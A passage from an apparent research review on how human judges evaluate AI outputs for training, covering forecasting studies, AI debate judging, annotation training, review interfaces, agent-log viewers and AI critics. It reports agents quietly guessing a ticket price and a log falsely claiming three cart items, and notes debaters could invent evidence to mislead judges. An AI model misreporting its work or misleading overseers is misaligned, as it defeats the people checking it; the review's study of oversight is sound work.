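
The elite teams' results are harder to interpret. If first-year success had been luck, the top 60 would have fallen back to the average in the second year. Even with real skill, they should have slipped a little, since anyone who finishes in the top 2% has usually had some luck. They did not slip at all, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same result two years in a row, so something must have made up for the lost luck. Mellers and colleagues think that top performers improved faster because they worked together, but the new title or extra effort could also have contributed. They put all 60 into elite teams and had no matching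 group of top performers working alone, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right people and how much from grouping them.

### Who forecasts well

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 participants over two years of the tournament and found that individual accuracy was surprisingly consistent. Before the tournament, it was unclear whether forecasting skill existed. Sceptics argued that world politics is radically unpredictable and that an accurate forecast is a lucky match between events and somebody's preconceptions, so people who did well on one set of questions would do no better than others on the next.

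Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they reasoned well, knew more about politics and were open-minded, meaning that they weighed evidence without favouring their own prior view. Those who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often also tended to be more accurate. These findings are correlations, unlike the effects of training and teamwork. People who revise often may do so because they care more about the task, and requiring everyone to revise weekly would not make the others care.

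It is uncertain whether the same traits would identify good judges in a labelling workforce. Everyone in the tournament had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests to enter, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. A trait that separates good from very good forecasters in such a group might matter either more or less among people hired to compare chatbot answers.

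The tournament did not test paying for accuracy. Participants who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. They could see their own scores and leader boards of the top 10% in their condition. Training and teamwork therefore worked without a bonus for accuracy. Because everyone had leader boards, their contribution is unknown.

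### What forecasting has that AI training often lacks

Forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so forecasters can be scored without anyone judging how well they reasoned. By the end of the first year, 85 questions had closed, and the project could rank its forecasters by how close they had come. Irving and Askell based their hope of finding "superjudges" on this kind of result. But when a person compares two essays or reviews a research plan, that person and the developer may never learn which verdicts were wrong.

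Forecasters also had an average of 102 days per question, with news arriving throughout, whereas a labeller usually decides in one sitting. An election result does not depend on what forecasters find persuasive, but an answer from a system trained on human approval does depend on what its judges find persuasive. The tournament therefore shows that good judgement exists and that short training improves it where feedback is available, but choosing judges for AI training requires finding a substitute for that feedback.

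### A training programme for judges of AI debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues hired people to judge debates between AI models. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, could read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The researchers knew the correct answers.

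The researchers recruited 30 people through the crowdworking platform Pareto. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning, which Pareto assessed through referrals and its own vetting. Recruits earned $35 an hour, including during training. In the first week, each recruit answered 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate* and saw the correct answer after each one. They answered six questions under each of four procedures: debate and consultancy, each with and without the chance to question the models.

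In the second week, the recruits answered 24 hard questions about the stories without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality, which left 21 judges. The researchers had the answer key but chose not to rank people by accuracy, because they wanted a method that would carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions whose answers are unknown.

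The last step was calibration. During the first week, the recruits had also seen an overall score from a quadratic rule, which works like the Brier score and rewards honest probabilities. Many found it confusing and concluded that they should claim the highest possible confidence every time. The arithmetic above shows that this is a losing strategy, but the score could not encourage honesty in recruits who misunderstood it. Khan and colleagues took the score off the screen, told the judges to aim for well-calibrated answers, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

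After five weeks of trial batches, Khan and colleagues' judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 new questions. They were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. The judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. At the same threshold, Carro and colleagues' online recruits were right only 74% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that the calibration practice caused the difference, because the two studies used different questions and models, and Khan and colleagues' judges were more accurate to begin with.

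The same problem affects any claim about the programme as a whole. All 21 judges had been through the same recruitment, training and filtering. They can't be compared with an untrained group, because there wasn't one, or with the nine people who left, because those nine did not judge the final questions. The experiment gives good evidence that debate beats consultancy, since the same judges did both, but it doesn't measure how much the two weeks of preparation improved anyone. The filtering probably added little. Even with a perfect test, keeping the best 21 of 30 would raise average skill by only about half a standard deviation, according to the selection formula given earlier.

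After the filtering, Khan and colleagues compared their ranking of judges by agreement with a ranking by accuracy. The two were very similar, which is encouraging, and that is likely when most people are right most of the time. If the consensus is wrong on 5% of the questions, a judge's agreement with it can differ from that judge's accuracy by at most five percentage points, because only those questions can produce a difference. If the consensus is wrong on 40% of them, as with the judges who always choose the longer answer, the gap can reach 40 points, and agreement is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Khan and colleagues could check how often the consensus was wrong because they had the answer key. A developer without one would have to guess, or check a sample against much more careful verdicts.

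Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts and recorded what had gone wrong, sometimes listing several causes for one verdict. In 67% of the errors in debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by picking weak quotations. The judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25%, and had used bad logic, followed a mistaken hunch or clicked the wrong answer in about 11%. Since judges were wrong in 12% of debates, eliminating all of these mistakes by judges would have raised accuracy by about four percentage points at most. Skilled judges could have made more difference in consultancy, where in 74% of errors the judge had failed to draw the crucial evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer.

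Combining judges raised accuracy more than perfect attention could have. When Khan and colleagues pooled several verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling averaged out the debaters' lapses as well as the judges'. The researchers do not know which mattered more. If most of the gain came from averaging out the debaters' lapses, pooling ten judges who read the same transcript would help much less than pooling ten who each read a different one.

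### When agreement rises because people have seen the answers

A training programme can look much more successful than it was. *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) collected online conversations in which small groups discussed chess puzzles. For each message, annotators recorded what it did (proposed a move, gave a reason and so on), whether the speaker hedged, and whether a message of that kind would help the group if an AI assistant sent it.

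Fourteen candidates took a paid one-hour training session with written guidelines, and all labelled the same 34-message conversation. The researchers hired the 12 candidates whose labels best matched a set of reference labels. Those 12 agreed with the reference on 65.4% of labels on their first attempt and 92.3% by the end of training. The share of messages on which all three labels matched rose from 35.3% to 83.8%.

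Between the first and final scores, the candidates looked at the reference labels for those same 34 messages and revised their own. A candidate who copied every reference label without understanding it would have scored 100%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the final figure measures how candidates responded to the reference and should not be read as agreement between independent annotators. They ranked the candidates on their first attempts, before anyone had seen the answers, which is the right way to use such a test for hiring.

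A later check gives a better idea of how consistent the labels are. The researchers had 12 of the 107 conversations labelled again independently and compared the new labels with the old. The table shows kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

| Label | First attempt against the reference | After seeing the reference | Later independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message did | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
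| Whether the speaker hedged | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Usefulness for an AI assistant | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |

The last column covers different messages and compares one annotator's labels with another's instead of with the reference, so it does not measure the effect of training either. But a project that relies on the usefulness label should expect agreement nearer to 0.61 than to 0.84. Agreement on hedging stayed high, probably because the guidelines reduced it to spotting words such as "maybe" and "I think". Labelling usefulness requires judging what would help a group, so it is more like the judgements that AI developers want.

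A fair test of training would use items the trainees have never seen. Half the trainees could take test A before training and test B afterwards, and the other half could take the tests in the opposite order, in case one is easier. An untrained group would take both tests too, since people improve with practice alone. Even then, if the reference answers are only the project leaders' opinions, a rise in scores would show only that trainees had learned to agree with the leaders.

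In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) reduced labelling errors by choosing simulated annotators partly on their mood and fatigue. The difficulty is that Mortágua had programmed in how much fatigue harms their performance.

### Does judging skill carry over to new subjects?

Irving and Askell left open whether someone who judges well in one subject will judge well in another. The forecasting results are somewhat encouraging, because people who did well on some questions tended to do well on others, and the questions covered subjects as different as oil prices, votes at the United Nations and the survival of governments. But all were short-term questions about world affairs, and none of the experiments described above measured the same people's accuracy in two different fields.

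The traits of good forecasters suggest that only some of their skill would transfer to other kinds of judging. Reasoning ability and a willingness to weigh unwelcome evidence should help with almost any subject, but knowing how the UN Security Council works would not help anyone review code. The habits of the best forecasters, such as constantly following current affairs, need time and fresh information that a labelling task may not provide.

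Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions about magazine articles, then gave them hard questions about fiction. The judges did well on the hard questions, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether the training helped. What they learned may also apply only to that debate format. In a survey that 16 of the 21 judges answered, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. That is sensible when a program has checked every quotation against the story, but Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. Judges who have learned to rely on verified quotations would need another method to decide, for example, whether an experiment had a suitable control group. Until there is direct evidence that judging skill transfers to other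 kinds of task, developers should retest good judges on each new kind.

### Does subject expertise make a better judge?

Expert status is a poor guide to accuracy in political forecasting. In a study Tetlock published in 2005, professionals estimated the chances of events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa, and often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Mellers, Stone and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which the wording of risky choices swayed intelligence analysts more than college students. Mellers and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have picked up bad habits in an environment that made learning hard.

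Among the tournament's 743 forecasters, those who knew more about politics were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who had only read the headlines might see majority support and expect a quick vote, while one who knew the institution would also know the many ways to delay it. These findings are compatible with Tetlock's because he compared professionals with statistical models, whereas the later study compared better-informed volunteers with worse-informed ones. A short test of relevant knowledge may therefore be a better way to screen judges than their job titles.

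The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked the relevant knowledge by design, and debate made up for most of that lack. With debates, they scored 88%, close to the 89% scored in earlier research by people who could read the stories and answered hard questions from the same collection. Khan and colleagues think readers would score above 89% on the questions selected for their experiment, so some gap probably remains.

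However, the only expertise the judges lacked was knowledge of a story that any of them could have read and understood in about an hour. A debater only had to quote the right passage. A specialist in medicine or computer security also knows which passages matter and what follows from them, and someone without that training may read a genuine quotation and draw the wrong conclusion. Khan and colleagues list among their study's limits that their debaters' only advantage was having more information, while future systems may also be better at reasoning.

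Zhu and colleagues' annotators did not need to know how to play chess, because they never saw the board and were told not to consider whether a suggested move was good. Stockfish, a chess program, could score the groups' chess separately. AI training can divide the work in the same way when a program can check correctness and people judge only qualities such as tone or clarity. When no program can check correctness, somebody has to know the subject well enough to tell a sound argument from one that merely quotes its sources accurately.

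## Experiments on how the material is laid out for review

A judge who knows the subject still has to find the part of the answer where that knowledge matters. Several research groups have tried to make this easier by changing what the judge sees on screen, without adding an AI's opinion about which answer is better. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface affect its users.

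### What a decision point is

Suppose someone asks how to appeal against a parking fine, and an AI system writes two answers. Answer A is 600 words long and is clear, friendly and thorough, but one of its roughly 40 sentences gives the deadline as 60 days when it is really 28. Answer B is shorter and plainer, and gets the deadline right. Anyone who follows A may lose the right to appeal, so B is better. The sentence with the wrong deadline is the decision point, because judges will choose B if they notice the error and will probably choose A for its thoroughness if they don't.

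A judge reading 240 words a minute spends two and a half minutes on A, including about four seconds on the false sentence. To choose B, the judge must notice that sentence and either know the deadline or look it up. If half the judges notice the sentence and 60% of those know or check the deadline, only 30% will choose B, and a majority vote will probably go to A. A layout that got every judge to consider the sentence would raise the share choosing B to 60%, and a large panel would then usually get it right. To raise the share above 60%, the developer would also have to give judges the deadline.

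The decision point depends on what the text is compared with, as well as on the text itself. If B gave the same wrong deadline, the verdict would depend on something else. The decision point can also be an omission. If A never mentioned a deadline, there would be no sentence to highlight.

There is some evidence that readers miss decisive lines, or read them without taking them in. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how AI models respond when a user's question contains a false statement. The answers averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three challenged the statement. The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate false statements before and after reading such answers. When English speakers read answers with an outright correction in the first fifth of the text, they rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time afterwards. When the correction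 was indirect, the figure was 28.7%. Some readers may have noticed the correction and not believed it. The participants also thought they were evaluating suggested search terms, so a judge looking for errors might do better.

### Where a decision point can get lost

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides the path from an AI system to a verdict into five stages. The interface selects outputs to show (data sampling), turns them into a form people can take in (visual transformation) and puts them on a screen (interactive display). The judge then explores them (analysis and interaction) and submits a verdict (feedback). The parking deadline could get lost at several of these stages. For example, a summary might leave it out, or the judge might skim past it.

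Shi uses the stages to compare six existing interfaces and reports no new experiment. Some are meant to collect more comparisons per sitting. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, judges ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 36 are not independent, because a judge who misreads one answer may get all eight comparisons that involve it wrong. OpenAI therefore kept all the comparisons from one request together during training. Another interface, for simulated agents that move, groups similar behaviours in a circular chart and lets the judge compare whole groups. These two interfaces reduce the effort per comparison but don't help a judge find a false sentence in a long answer.

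### Highlighting words

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a simple highlighting aid with six trained annotators at Google. In the old interface, which the annotators had used for six months, they picked the best of five summaries of an article. The new one let them click on a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries, so they could easily see, for example, which summaries mentioned a central name. The annotators judged summaries of 500 articles in each interface, with three verdicts per article.

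With the new interface, agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, and the work took longer. But the task was also harder, because annotators now had to choose and rank as many good summaries as they saw fit, and they were new to the tool. Over the last 100 annotations, kappa recovered to 0.52. The pilot therefore doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting. There was also no answer key to show whether accuracy fell along with agreement.

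All six annotators said highlighting was useful, although one had never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool. The annotator who never highlighted was also the only one whose average agreement with the others did not fall (0.44 before and 0.46 after). This is weak evidence against highlighting, because that annotator started with the lowest agreement.

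The two heaviest users often highlighted different words. On the 71 articles where both used the tool, shared words made up 22% of one annotator's highlights and 56% of the other's. Judges asked to mark their own decision points may therefore not mark the same ones. The click records were more informative, because how often annotators changed their top choice was related to how well they agreed. A developer could use these changes to pick out comparisons that need a second look.

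### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses software to mark up the answers. A language model, GPT-4, breaks each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. Another program estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers. In the parking example, a line labelled "deadline" might connect "You have 60 days" with "You have 28 days". This would make the conflict hard to miss, though the judge would still have to find out which claim was right. The original answers remain available beside the claims.

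In an online experiment, 160 people each compared ten pairs of answers, five with DxHF and five as plain text. Their choices matched the reference verdict 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Among the 138 people who had expressed some uncertainty, the gap was 6.4 points. DxHF added 18 seconds per comparison on average, which cost about six pence at the study's rate of pay. A majority of three people using plain text would match the reference about 67% of the time if their errors were independent, but the developer would have to pay for three verdicts.

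The reference verdicts were crowdworkers' preferences, taken from a public Anthropic dataset. Shi and colleagues therefore measured agreement with earlier judges, though they call it accuracy. If the earlier judges had missed a false claim, a participant who caught it with the help of DxHF would have been marked wrong. The experiment used only ten pairs, after the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge.

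A layout can also change people's answers without making them better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the interface and judges' training systematically shifted the preferences people expressed, even though the reward that defined how good each behaviour was stayed the same. A difference in answers between two layouts therefore doesn't show that one is better unless someone knows the right answers.

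To find out which features of DxHF helped, Shi and colleagues asked another 36 people to do three comparisons with each of three versions. The full version scored 66.7%, the version without connecting lines 65.7%, and the version without relevance shading about 63%. Each figure rests on 108 verdicts, so the full version was ahead of the version without lines by one verdict and the version without shading by four. People rated the full version as more useful, but its higher score could easily be due to chance.

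In a simulation, Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the answers and then added a controlled amount of randomness to the choices. Splitting answers into claims helped when the simulated judges were unreliable, but the gains levelled off as the judges became more consistent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the simulated judges giving every claim comparison equal weight, whereas a person would know that a wrong deadline matters more than a wrong office address. But a person who reads only claims may miss other information, and one participant warned that judges using DxHF might never form an impression of the whole text. Shi and colleagues accept that the design suits factual comparisons better than judgements of coherence, tone or style.

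### Finding the first wrong step

In a mathematical solution, the decision point is often the first wrong step, because later steps may be wrong only as a result of it. In the best-known project of this kind, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of AI-written solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one. A reward model trained on the resulting labels, about 800,000 in all, was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. This comparison tested whether more detailed labels improve the reward model, not whether people judge solutions more accurately when they go step by step. Other researchers soon replaced much of the human labelling with automatic estimates, for example by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often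 it reached the known answer.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students at two US universities to one of four layouts and analysed the results of 125 of them. Each student checked ten four- to seven-step solutions to school mathematics problems and had to identify the wrong step if there was one. The three new layouts kept a colour-coded summary of the problem beside the solution. They presented the solution one step at a time, as lines of simplified computer code or as a diagram.

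| Layout | Right verdict | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three new layouts beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The new layouts did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy, and no two layouts differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic and p-value for verdicts, steps and time, which is almost certainly an error, so the pairwise comparisons are safer to rely on than the overall tests.

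The share of right verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who clicked "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. The students did not know the proportion, but a layout that only made them more suspicious would still have raised their scores. Each student saw just one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often students rejected correct work. The middle column, which shows how often they found the wrong step, is better evidence, because suspicion alone is not enough to identify which of four to seven steps is wrong. On that measure, the diagram improved on plain text by 19 percentage points.

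The new layouts changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change caused the gain. The problem summary may have mattered as much as the diagram, since it kept the original numbers in view for checking. The errors were inserted deliberately and were of nine known types, in problems that any undergraduate could solve. In harder mathematics, a judge may read the wrong step without recognising the error.

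### Showing one line at a time

*Pushback in a Haystack* used a different layout for its own labelling, which aimed to mark phrases that challenged or endorsed the user's false statement. Whole answers took too long to read, so the screen showed one target line at normal strength and greyed out the rest of the answer but kept it readable. Ten annotators, two for each of five languages, labelled 1,000 lines this way.

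Pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.80 to 0.89. No group labelled complete answers for comparison, so the study does not show how much the layout contributed to this agreement. For the four languages other than English, the annotators started from the lead annotator's labels on a translated version, which probably raised agreement. The English pair's kappa was 0.82.

The researchers report that their early disagreements often arose because one annotator had missed a phrase. That annotator agreed that the phrase counted once the other pointed it out. A screen that makes people consider every line might prevent such misses, but discussing the definitions would not.

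The annotators saw only some of the lines in the answers, however. An AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the answers for likely phrases, and the researchers used its results to choose which lines to show. They removed the model's labels so that these would not influence the annotators, but phrases it had missed were still less likely to be shown. The researchers later used the annotators' labels to test the same model as an automatic labeller, so the test probably understates how many phrases it misses.

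### Long records of AI agents' work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running commands and writing files. The record of these steps can be too long for anyone to read in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from three small studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology firm used a web-browsing agent that showed a running list of its actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket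 price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished record. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation format explained the answer in prose, with links to highlighted screenshots. The specification format was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and they could always consult the original record.

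| Summary | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was right | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The ranking is tentative because, with so few people, each gap in the first column comes to about three verdicts, and each format was tested on a different set of tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else. In the aquarium task, "find the prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the passes" is a sensible plan, but it doesn't show that the agent guessed one of the prices.

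For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between averages in standard deviations. People found errors faster (0.65 standard deviations less time), but the gain in accuracy was only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This would be a problem for a developer who weights verdicts by confidence.

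Tests of other viewers have mostly measured how quickly people can look things up. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered factual questions about two long records, one in the new viewer and one in an existing dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the new viewer and 145 with the dashboard, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out practice. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had five people search for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. All five used the two interfaces in the same order, so practice could account for any difference, and the researchers caution that their tasks may favour a visual tool. People in both studies knew what they were looking for, unlike the aquarium participants, who were not told to look for an invented ticket price.

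*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a viewer called VibeTrace that marks errors in red. In one example, a user compared two branches of an agent's work and saw three red marks in the second, one of them for a command with too many arguments. Computers report that kind of failure automatically. But no command fails when an agent guesses a price and carries on, so a viewer that relies on such reports would not mark the guess.

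### When the decision point is outside the highlights

Directing a judge's attention helps only if whoever directs it has a good idea of where the errors are. In DxHF, a program shades claims by relevance rather than accuracy, so a false claim that seems irrelevant will appear in pale grey. None of the studies above deliberately misplaced highlights to measure the harm, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how it could arise.

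Suppose judges reading plain text catch 50% of false sentences. With highlighting, they catch 90% of the false sentences that the software marks, but only 20% of those it leaves unmarked, because they now skim the rest. If the software marks a share h of the false sentences, judges catch

0.9h + 0.2(1 − h)

Judges catch more false sentences than the 50% they catch with plain text only if the software marks more than about 43% of them. Software that marks 80% would raise the catch rate to 76%. But training on these verdicts would remove mainly the errors that judges catch, most of which are marked, so the software would mark a smaller share of those that remain. If that share fell to a third, judges would catch only about 43% of false sentences, fewer than with plain text. A layout that passed its test before training would therefore need to be tested again afterwards.

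Omissions are harder still to catch, because the judge has nothing on the screen to mark. DxHF can reveal some of them, since a claim that appears in only one answer may point to a gap in the other. But if both answers leave out the appeal deadline, the judge sees two lists of true claims and no sign that anything is missing. The specification format comes closer to a solution, because someone can write "gives the correct deadline" on the checklist before either answer exists, and the item stays unticked if both answers omit it. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ranked this format first because it revealed what the agent had failed to find.

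A checklist is only as reliable as the evidence for each tick. In that study, the researchers filled in the checklists by hand from the agent's own record, and ticked a requirement whenever the record described it as met, even if it was not. Such records can be wrong. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart when it had added only two.

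## Experiments in which an AI points the judge to likely errors

Highlighting a word shows judges where to look, but not whether anything is wrong there. A second AI model can also explain what may be wrong. It quotes the questionable parts of the output and attaches an explanatory note to each, which researchers call a critique. The judge checks the critiques and decides whether the output is good enough.

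McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example in which a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. The model's answer includes a line that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The critique quotes this line and points out that the function would also open files in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir_old. A judge who knows some Python can confirm this in a minute, but could easily have missed the problem without the critique, because the line looks like a sensible precaution.

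A developer can show such a model's critiques to the judge on every output, which researchers at Google DeepMind call rater assistance. Alternatively, the developer can split the outputs, accepting the verdict when the model is confident and sending the rest to human judges, who may see no AI advice at all.

### A small example with flags

Suppose a batch of 100 outputs contains 10 with errors, and an assistant flags 8 of the faulty outputs and 12 of the sound ones. Assume that a judge notices half of the errors in unflagged outputs, never rejects a sound output, and always judges a flagged output correctly after checking it.

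| Judge | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the assistant | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Checks every flag and reads the other 80 outputs | 9 | 0 | 99 |
| Checks every flag and accepts the other 80 unread | 8 | 0 | 98 |
| Trusts every flag and accepts the other 80 unread | 8 | 12 | 86 |

Someone who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would be right 90 times, more often than the judge who trusts every flag. Training on that judge's verdicts would also penalise the system for 12 good answers.

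A judge who skips the unflagged outputs saves 80% of the reading and misses one error they would otherwise have caught. But once training has removed the kinds of error that judges catch, a judge who reads only flagged outputs will miss nearly all the remaining errors, while one who reads everything will still notice about half.

Real judges also make mistakes when they check flags. If the judge who skips the unflagged outputs wrongly accepts 3 of the 12 false flags, that judge is right 95 times, no better than without the assistant. So the assistant's value depends heavily on how well people recognise false alarms.

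### Early critiques found more faults and invented some

OpenAI researchers first tested AI-written critiques on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked labellers to list as many faults as they could in summaries of one aspect of a longer text. Labellers who also saw up to eight critiques found about 50% more faults.

To test whether labellers were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw the writer knew about. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted labellers'. But assisted labellers made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2.

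McAleese and colleagues used a stronger model, CriticGPT, to review computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs, so that people comparing critiques knew of at least one real bug. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than reviews people wrote alone.

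The researchers then had the critic review ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second labellers lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by about as much only 6% of the time. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The researchers also had no answer key, so they could not tell how many of the downgraded answers were really bad.

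Neither project trained a model on the assisted verdicts to test whether this produced a better model. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that critics could introduce new and consistent biases into the labels.

### Splitting sentences between people and an AI fact-checker

Google DeepMind's experiments tested assistance and splitting together. In *Scalable Oversight*, a July 2024 talk, Bridgers said the team chose fact-checking because it matters for safety, people already find it hard, and whether a statement is true is less a matter of opinion than whether an answer is good.

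*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The judges were people from the online platform Prolific with no particular skill in fact-checking.

The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

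The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people without assistance on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The size of the gain follows from a simple formula:

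gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, which were 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Splitting the work therefore helps only if people do better than the AI on the items where its confidence is low. If the developer also sends people many items that the AI handles well, the gain shrinks and can turn into a loss. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

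Splitting also leaves the AI's confident errors in place. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, including about 125 of the 1,638 where its verdict stood. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

### What the judge should see

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it, even though it was less accurate than they were on those sentences. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, each in a separate group of about 72 people. One group saw only the AI's search results. Others saw combinations of the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Another group saw a one-round debate, made up of two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts. Everyone who received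 assistance saw an on-screen warning that it could be misleading.

The table shows how often individual judges were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What the judge saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

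The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Judges who saw only the search results scored 68.7% and those who saw the debate scored 64.9%, neither clearly different from the score without assistance. The debate reports contained at least twice as much text as any other kind of assistance, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored them.

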